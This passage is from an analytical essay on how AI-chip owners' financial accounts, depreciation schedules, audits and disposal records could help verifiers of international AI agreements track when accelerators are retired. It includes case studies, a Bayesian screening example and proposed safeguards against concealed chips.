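Anthropic's figures became public only because it wants to sell shares. A private American company has no general duty to publish accounts, so an AI developer or GPU cloud that raises money privately can own many accelerators without disclosing their cost or useful life. Its lenders will usually know both. An agreement could require the company to give a verifier the same schedule of equipment it gives its bank.

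Governments own accelerators too. Public laboratories such as Oak Ridge announce when their supercomputers enter and leave service, but military and intelligence agencies don't publish comparable records for classified systems. Government-wide accounts combine computers with far larger amounts of other equipment.

China's three large listed cloud companies do not all follow the same accounting standards. Alibaba and Baidu follow American standards, so an outsider has to work out their removals in much the same way as Alphabet's. Tencent follows international standards, one of which, IAS 16, requires a company to show how the book value of each class of property changed during the year, with separate figures for additions, disposals, depreciation and exchange differences. A reader can therefore look up the book value of the equipment Tencent disposed of, which usually takes guesswork for an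 American company.

The disposals figure is of limited help because a fully depreciated server has no book value and adds nothing to it. An outsider still has to compare original cost and accumulated depreciation at the start and end of the year. All three companies also group their servers under broad headings for computer equipment, without listing accelerators separately.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest users of AI chips, is private and doesn't publish full accounts. Chinese companies also rent accelerators in other countries, and those chips belong on their owners' books. A verifier who added up the equipment of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would miss some of the chips inside China and the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad.

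## How far a verifier can rely on the disclosures

When a company publishes accounts, the best reason to believes its estimates of useful life is that it made them for investors rather than for a verifier. Microsoft extended the useful life of its servers to six years in 2022 and Alphabet did the same in 2023, when there was no AI agreement and so no inspector to mislead. An outside auditor also reviews the accounts, executives who deceive investors can face fraud charges, and professional investors search the footnotes for mistakes.

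The main reason to doubt the disclosures is that managers choose the estimated useful life, and a longer one raises profit immediately. Meta's extension to 5.5 years added $2.59 billion to its net income in 2025, and Burry's accusation against the hyperscalers is based on this incentive. Cooper expects the prospect of later losses to keep managers realistic, but notes that companies may leave losses on disposals out of the adjusted profit figures they present to investors. A manager may also have collected a bonus and left the company before the losses appear.

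Companies have a motive to exaggerate how long their servers will last, but that doesn't prove that any of them has. Microsoft and Google rented out their older GPUs for seven years on average, so a six-year depreciation schedule is not obviously too long.

### What an auditor tests

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, which they can combine:

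- Examine the process, data and assumptions the company used.
- Develop an estimate of their own and compare the two.
- Look at relevant events after the date of the accounts.

To test a company's estimate that its servers last six years, an auditor might compare it with the company's records of past removals, or check whether the company scrapped a large batch of servers soon after the financial year ended.

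A useful life depends partly on what the company intends to do. Under the standard, the auditor should also consider whether the company has carried out its stated intentions before, what its budgets and minutes show, why it chose its plan and whether it can afford to follow it. A verifier would most like to see the documents behind these checks.

An auditor only has to decide whether the company's estimate of the chips' useful life is reasonable. Suppose a company with $12 billion of accelerators earns $100 billion a year before tax. Choosing six years instead of five lowers its annual depreciation by $0.4 billion, or 0.4% of its profit. An auditor who thinks anything from five to seven years is reasonable has no grounds to object to six. That range leaves a verifier with two years of uncertainty about when the chips will be retired.

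When the PCAOB adopted its standard on auditing estimates in 2018, it acknowledged that estimates had "proven challenging for auditors", and Compliance Week reported that PCAOB inspectors often criticized the major firms' work on them. Under the standard, auditors are to consider whether a series of changes to estimates adds up to bias. That seems relevant to a company like Meta, which has three times since 2022 lengthened its estimate of how long its servers last, but the public rarely learns what auditors conclude.

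Auditors sometimes draw attention to whose books the equipment is on, which matters more to a verifier. Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* (2026) reports that Ernst & Young accepted Meta's decision to keep Hyperion, a $27 billion data center project, off its balance sheet, but called it one of the hardest judgments in the audit.

### Tax depreciation

Companies calculate depreciation separately for their tax returns, under different rules. In 2025 the United States restored the right to deduct the full cost of most equipment in its first year. A company that buys $12 billion of accelerators can therefore deduct the full amount from its taxable income at once, while charging $2 billion a year for six years in its published accounts. At the 21% federal rate, it pays $2.1 billion less tax in the first year than if it had deducted only $2 billion, and $0.42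 billion more in each of the next five.

An owner planning to keep its chips for three years gets the same tax deduction as one planning to keep them for nine, so the deduction doesn't indicate when the chips will be retired. It also doesn't change the published depreciation schedule. In *Investment, Accounting, and the Salience of the Corporate Income Tax*, Edgerton (2011) found that investment tax credits, which affect accounting profits, had more impact on investment than faster tax depreciation, which does not. This suggests that managers care about reported profit as well as cash, which is a reason to be wary of any estimate that raises reported profit.

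A tax return could help a verifier learn that a company has sold its chips, because a company that has deducted their full cost generally owes tax on the proceeds. But companies' tax returns are confidential, and a chip that the company gives away or scraps for nothing produces no proceeds to tax.

### Why companies change their schedules

Research on other industries gives some idea of which depreciation changes to take seriously. In *Depreciation-policy changes*, Keating and Zimmerman (1999) found that companies that adopted an income-raising method for all their assets later performed worse than companies that adopted one only for new assets. One plausible explanation is that managers who expect trouble want the larger immediate boost to income. Changes that did not raise income tended to accompany changes in a company's investment opportunities. A 1981 tax law also affected how often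 companies adopted new methods and revised their estimates, so some changes had little to do with how long equipment lasted.

The hyperscalers' extensions raised income and covered existing servers, but they were revised estimates rather than new methods, so the finding about poor performance does not directly apply to them. Amazon's cut to five years lowered its profit, so it is more like the changes that did not raise income. A verifier should generally give more weight to a shortened useful life than to a lengthened one, at least while companies have no reason to shorten their schedules to influence the verifier.

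A schedule may also influence when equipment is replaced. Jackson, Liu and Cecchini (2009), in *Economic consequences of firms' depreciation method choice*, found that companies using accelerated depreciation invested significantly more than those using the straight-line method, and that companies invested less after switching to straight-line. Reluctance to report a loss may partly explain this. After three years of a six-year life, a $30,000 chip has a book value of $15,000 under the straight-line method, but only about $8,600 under the accelerated method described earlier. A manager who dislikes reporting losses therefore has more reason to keep the chip under the straight-line method. If data center managers think this way, a six-year schedule is partly self-fulfilling, and lengthening it could delay some retirements.

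### Waste Management's garbage trucks

The American company Waste Management shows how wrong an audited schedule can be. In 2002 the SEC sued six of the company's former executives. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, the operating units depreciated each garbage truck over eight years and assumed it would then be worth nothing. Headquarters replaced those assumptions when it combined the units' results, and in 1993 it used a 12-year life and a $30,000 resale value. For a truck that cost $150,000, this would cut the annual charge from $18,750 to $10,000.

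The SEC alleged that management made unsupported changes to the lives or resale values of its vehicles, containers or equipment in each of the nine years from 1988 to 1996. Every change lowered depreciation expense, most came in the fourth quarter, and the company didn't tell investors about any of them. In 1992 the auditor, Arthur Andersen, recommended a thorough study of the appropriate lives, and management refused. A company controller began one anyway in November 1995. When its results contradicted the official resale values, the finance chief, James Koenig, allegedly ordered the research stopped and every copy of the memo destroyed.

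The audit did not protect investors. The SEC alleged that Andersen had identified the improper practices and measured much of their effect, but approved the accounts after secretly agreeing to let management write off past errors over as long as ten years. In 1998, in what was then the largest restatement in history, the company admitted overstating its pre-tax profits by about $1.7 billion since 1992. Depreciation caused only part of the overstatement. Other causes included landfill costs that the company had failed to expense.

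Legal liability came late and cost some of the executives little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waste Firm Settles SEC Fraud Suit*, four of them settled for $30.87 million, of which the company paid $26.84 million. The former chief executive, Dean Buntrock, paid $2.3 million, against gains the SEC had estimated at $16.9 million. The SEC announced a harsher judgment against Koenig, who had to pay more than $4 million and was permanently barred from running a public company.

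There is no evidence of a similar fraud at the hyperscalers, which announce their changes and disclose the effect on profit. But in the fraud case, the eight-year figure came from the people who ran the trucks, while those who reported the profits used 12 years. A verifier with the right to request documents should therefore ask for the replacement dates that data center staff use in their planning, and treat a large gap between those dates and the published life as a reason to look further.

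### What proposals for AI agreements would use

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, but only two include financial intelligence. None of the measures it compares involves depreciation schedules, so checking declared retirements against such schedules appears to be a new idea.

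One of the two exceptions, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), suggests that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare financial data with customs records. This would help a verifier find chips when someone buys them, whereas depreciation data are mainly evidence of when chips are retired. The paper names shell companies as a way to evade financial monitoring, and they would work just as well against a verifier who relied on published accounts.

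Published accounts would have a minor role in most other schemes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. It classes open-source information, which would include company accounts, as a less robust supplement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise think that methods requiring no cooperation can reveal the broad outline of a state's investment in computing but have limited use for checking what its computers do.

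The proposals are more specific about registries and disposal:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would later add a chain of custody for each chip and random audits.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, treats locating chips as one of three illustrative goals in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work. The full report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describes a registry in which every sale requires an update with the new owner and location.
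- *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* would confine data center chips to declared production, data center, storage and elimination facilities, apart from limited time in transit.
- Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of transfers and would count a decommissioned chip as working until someone has certified its destruction.

These rules all work without a useful-life estimate. But four of the six companies in the suggested registry are hyperscalers that already publish one, so a verifier could easily compare the two sources.

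### Forecasting when a declaration will need updating

A verifier can most safely use a depreciation schedule to plan its own work. Suppose a party declares 100,000 accelerators in 2026 and the owner depreciates them over six years. If actual lives are spread around six years as in the earlier example, the verifier should expect about 10,000 removals in 2030, 20,000 in 2031, 40,000 in 2032, 20,000 in 2033 and 10,000 in 2034. It can schedule staff for the busy years and ask the owner in 2029 about its plans. If the party instead removes 40,000 chips in 2031, twice the expected number, the verifier has reason to ask why.

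A departure from the forecast wouldn't justify an accusation, because honest owners will often retire chips earlier or later than predicted. Google kept its P100s for nine years, and an owner refitting a building may clear out thousands of chips ahead of schedule. A company can also revise its useful-life estimate without moving any machines.

A party that knew about the forecast could try to manipulate it. If it planned to divert chips to a secret site after four years, it would want a four-year depreciation schedule, so that their removal looked normal. A shorter schedule lowers reported profit at first but doesn't change the total over the chips' life. Most listed companies would dislike the early fall in profit, but a state-owned company might not care, and a government could compensate a private one. Investor scrutiny would be little help, since investors usually worry about schedules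 that are too long.

### Retirements that leave no trace

A company that scraps chips early has to expense their remaining book value. If the 40,000 accelerators in the earlier example cost $30,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total, and are scrapped after four years of a six-year life, the owner has to expense the remaining $400 million. If a party declares an early mass retirement and the owner's accounts contain no charge like Amazon's $920 million, the chips may not have been scrapped.

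At a very large company, even a big retirement may be too small to disclose separately. Auditors often use about 5% of pre-tax profit as a starting point for deciding what is material to investors. For a company that earns $100 billion before tax, that is $5 billion, and the company could scrap 500,000 of these four-year-old chips before its loss reached that amount. Disclosures should be more informative for a specialist GPU cloud with thin profits.

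An honest retirement can also lack a matching charge for several reasons:

- The chips were already fully depreciated.
- The owner sold them for about their book value.
- The owner had written them down in an earlier year.
- The declaration and the accounts cover different periods.
- The chips belonged to a leasing company.

Leasing is likely to become a more common explanation. Moody's (2026) counted $969 billion of lease commitments at the five largest American hyperscalers, before discounting future payments. Most were for leases that had not yet begun. The commitments are mainly for data centers, but chip leases like Anthropic's raise the same problem.

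The simplest way to evade a check of the accounts against the declaration is to wait until the chips are fully depreciated. A party that did not want to wait could record the loss as if it had scrapped the chips, then move them to a secret site. The accounts and the declaration would agree even though both were false. The party could also sell the chips at book value to a shell company it controls. Agreement between the two records is therefore only weak evidence that the chips are gone.

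Someone inside the company might still expose the scheme, because moving thousands of chips takes many people. Wasil and colleagues suggest the SEC's whistleblower program as a model. The program pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

### How much a mismatch should change a verifier's mind

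A simple calculation shows how cautious the verifier should be. Suppose that 5% of retirement declarations are false, and that the accounts fail to match 60% of the false declarations and 30% of the true ones. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a declaration with a mismatch is false is:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.03 ÷ 0.315 ≈ 9.5%

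The same calculation for 1,000 declarations gives:

| | False | True | Total | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts don't match | 30 | 285 | 315 | 9.5% |
| Accounts match | 20 | 665 | 685 | 2.9% |
| All declarations | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A mismatch nearly doubles the probability that a declaration is false, but more than 90% of the parties with mismatches are honest. A verifier that inspected 100 declarations would find about ten false ones if it chose from the mismatches and about five if it chose at random. That improvement is worth a few days of reading, but a verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon lose the parties' cooperation.

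The improvement depends on mismatches being more common in false declarations than in true ones. If cheats tidy their accounts until only 30% of false declarations have a mismatch, the accounts no longer help. If they cut the rate to 15%, a declaration with a mismatch has only a 2.6% chance of being false, about half the average, and a verifier still following the old rule would do worse than one choosing at random. The verifier should therefore use its inspection results to keep checking whether mismatches still predict false declarations.

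### Choosing where to inspect

Accounts can help a verifier decide which companies to look at, but not which buildings. This is a serious limit because outsiders already know much more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of large data centers covered only 15% of the chips. Another 1.12 million chips belonged to owners in China, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Accounts mostly add detail about the 15.7 million chips already traced to companies, while a hidden facility is more likely to hold chips from the remaining 3.36 million.

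A verifier could start with companies whose accounts don't match their declarations, then compare power use at their sites over time. If a company has supposedly retired 14,000 H100s from a site and installed nothing new, but the site draws as much electricity as before, the verifier should investigate it early. Acquisitions, exchange rates and lease reclassifications will also produce innocent mismatches, so the verifier should ask for an explanation before sending inspectors.

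A party that knew how the verifier chose its targets could keep its secret chips with a private company or a military agency that publishes no accounts. It could also create harmless discrepancies at one company to draw inspectors away from another. The obvious defense is to choose some inspections at random. If the verifier can visit 20 of 100 declared sites a year, and chooses 15 on the evidence and five at random from the other 85, a site with perfect paperwork still has about a 6% chance of a visit each year, or 26% over five years. Inspectors on these random visits could discover that chips are missing from a declared site, but they won't find an undeclared building.

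### Certificates, recyclers' records and retirement notices

Records of what happened to particular chips are better evidence of retirement than a schedule for the average server.

| Record | What it covers | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposal certificate | Particular chips, if it lists serial numbers | After destruction | The issuer may depend on the owner for business |
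| Recycler's records | Equipment received, sometimes only by weight | After delivery | The recycler may resell working chips |
| Cloud retirement notice | A type of virtual machine | Usually 12 to 24 months before the end date | Covers only rented hardware, not what happens to it afterward |
| Depreciation schedule | An average over many kinds of equipment | Years ahead | Doesn't identify chips |

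Retirement notices are the most useful of these disclosures for timing, because a cloud company that issues a false one loses customers. Disposal certificates are the most useful for deciding whether to delete an entry. Suppose that 80% of false declarations lack a valid certificate, compared with 8% of true ones. A missing certificate would then raise the probability of a false declaration from 5% to about 34%, and a missing certificate together with a mismatch in the accounts would raise it to about 51%. The 51% figure assumes that the two problems arise independently, which is doubtful if the same careless office prepares both the certificates and the accounts.

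Recyclers' records are most useful as a check on the certificates. If an owner has certificates for 40,000 destroyed accelerators but its recycler received only 25,000, the owner or the recycler has to explain the difference. The check is much less reliable if the owner controls the recycler, so an agreement could require owners to use recyclers that the verifier has approved, or to destroy chips in front of inspectors at declared elimination facilities.

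Even then, a party could destroy broken cards labeled with the serial numbers of working ones. Inspectors could guard against this by switching on a sample of the chips and reading their built-in identifiers before destruction. The number of cards that don't start would need a separate limit, based on how many chips ordinarily fail. If that limit were the 4,900 failures estimated earlier for 100,000 accelerators over five years, a party that brought in 20,000 dead accelerators would have to explain where they came from.
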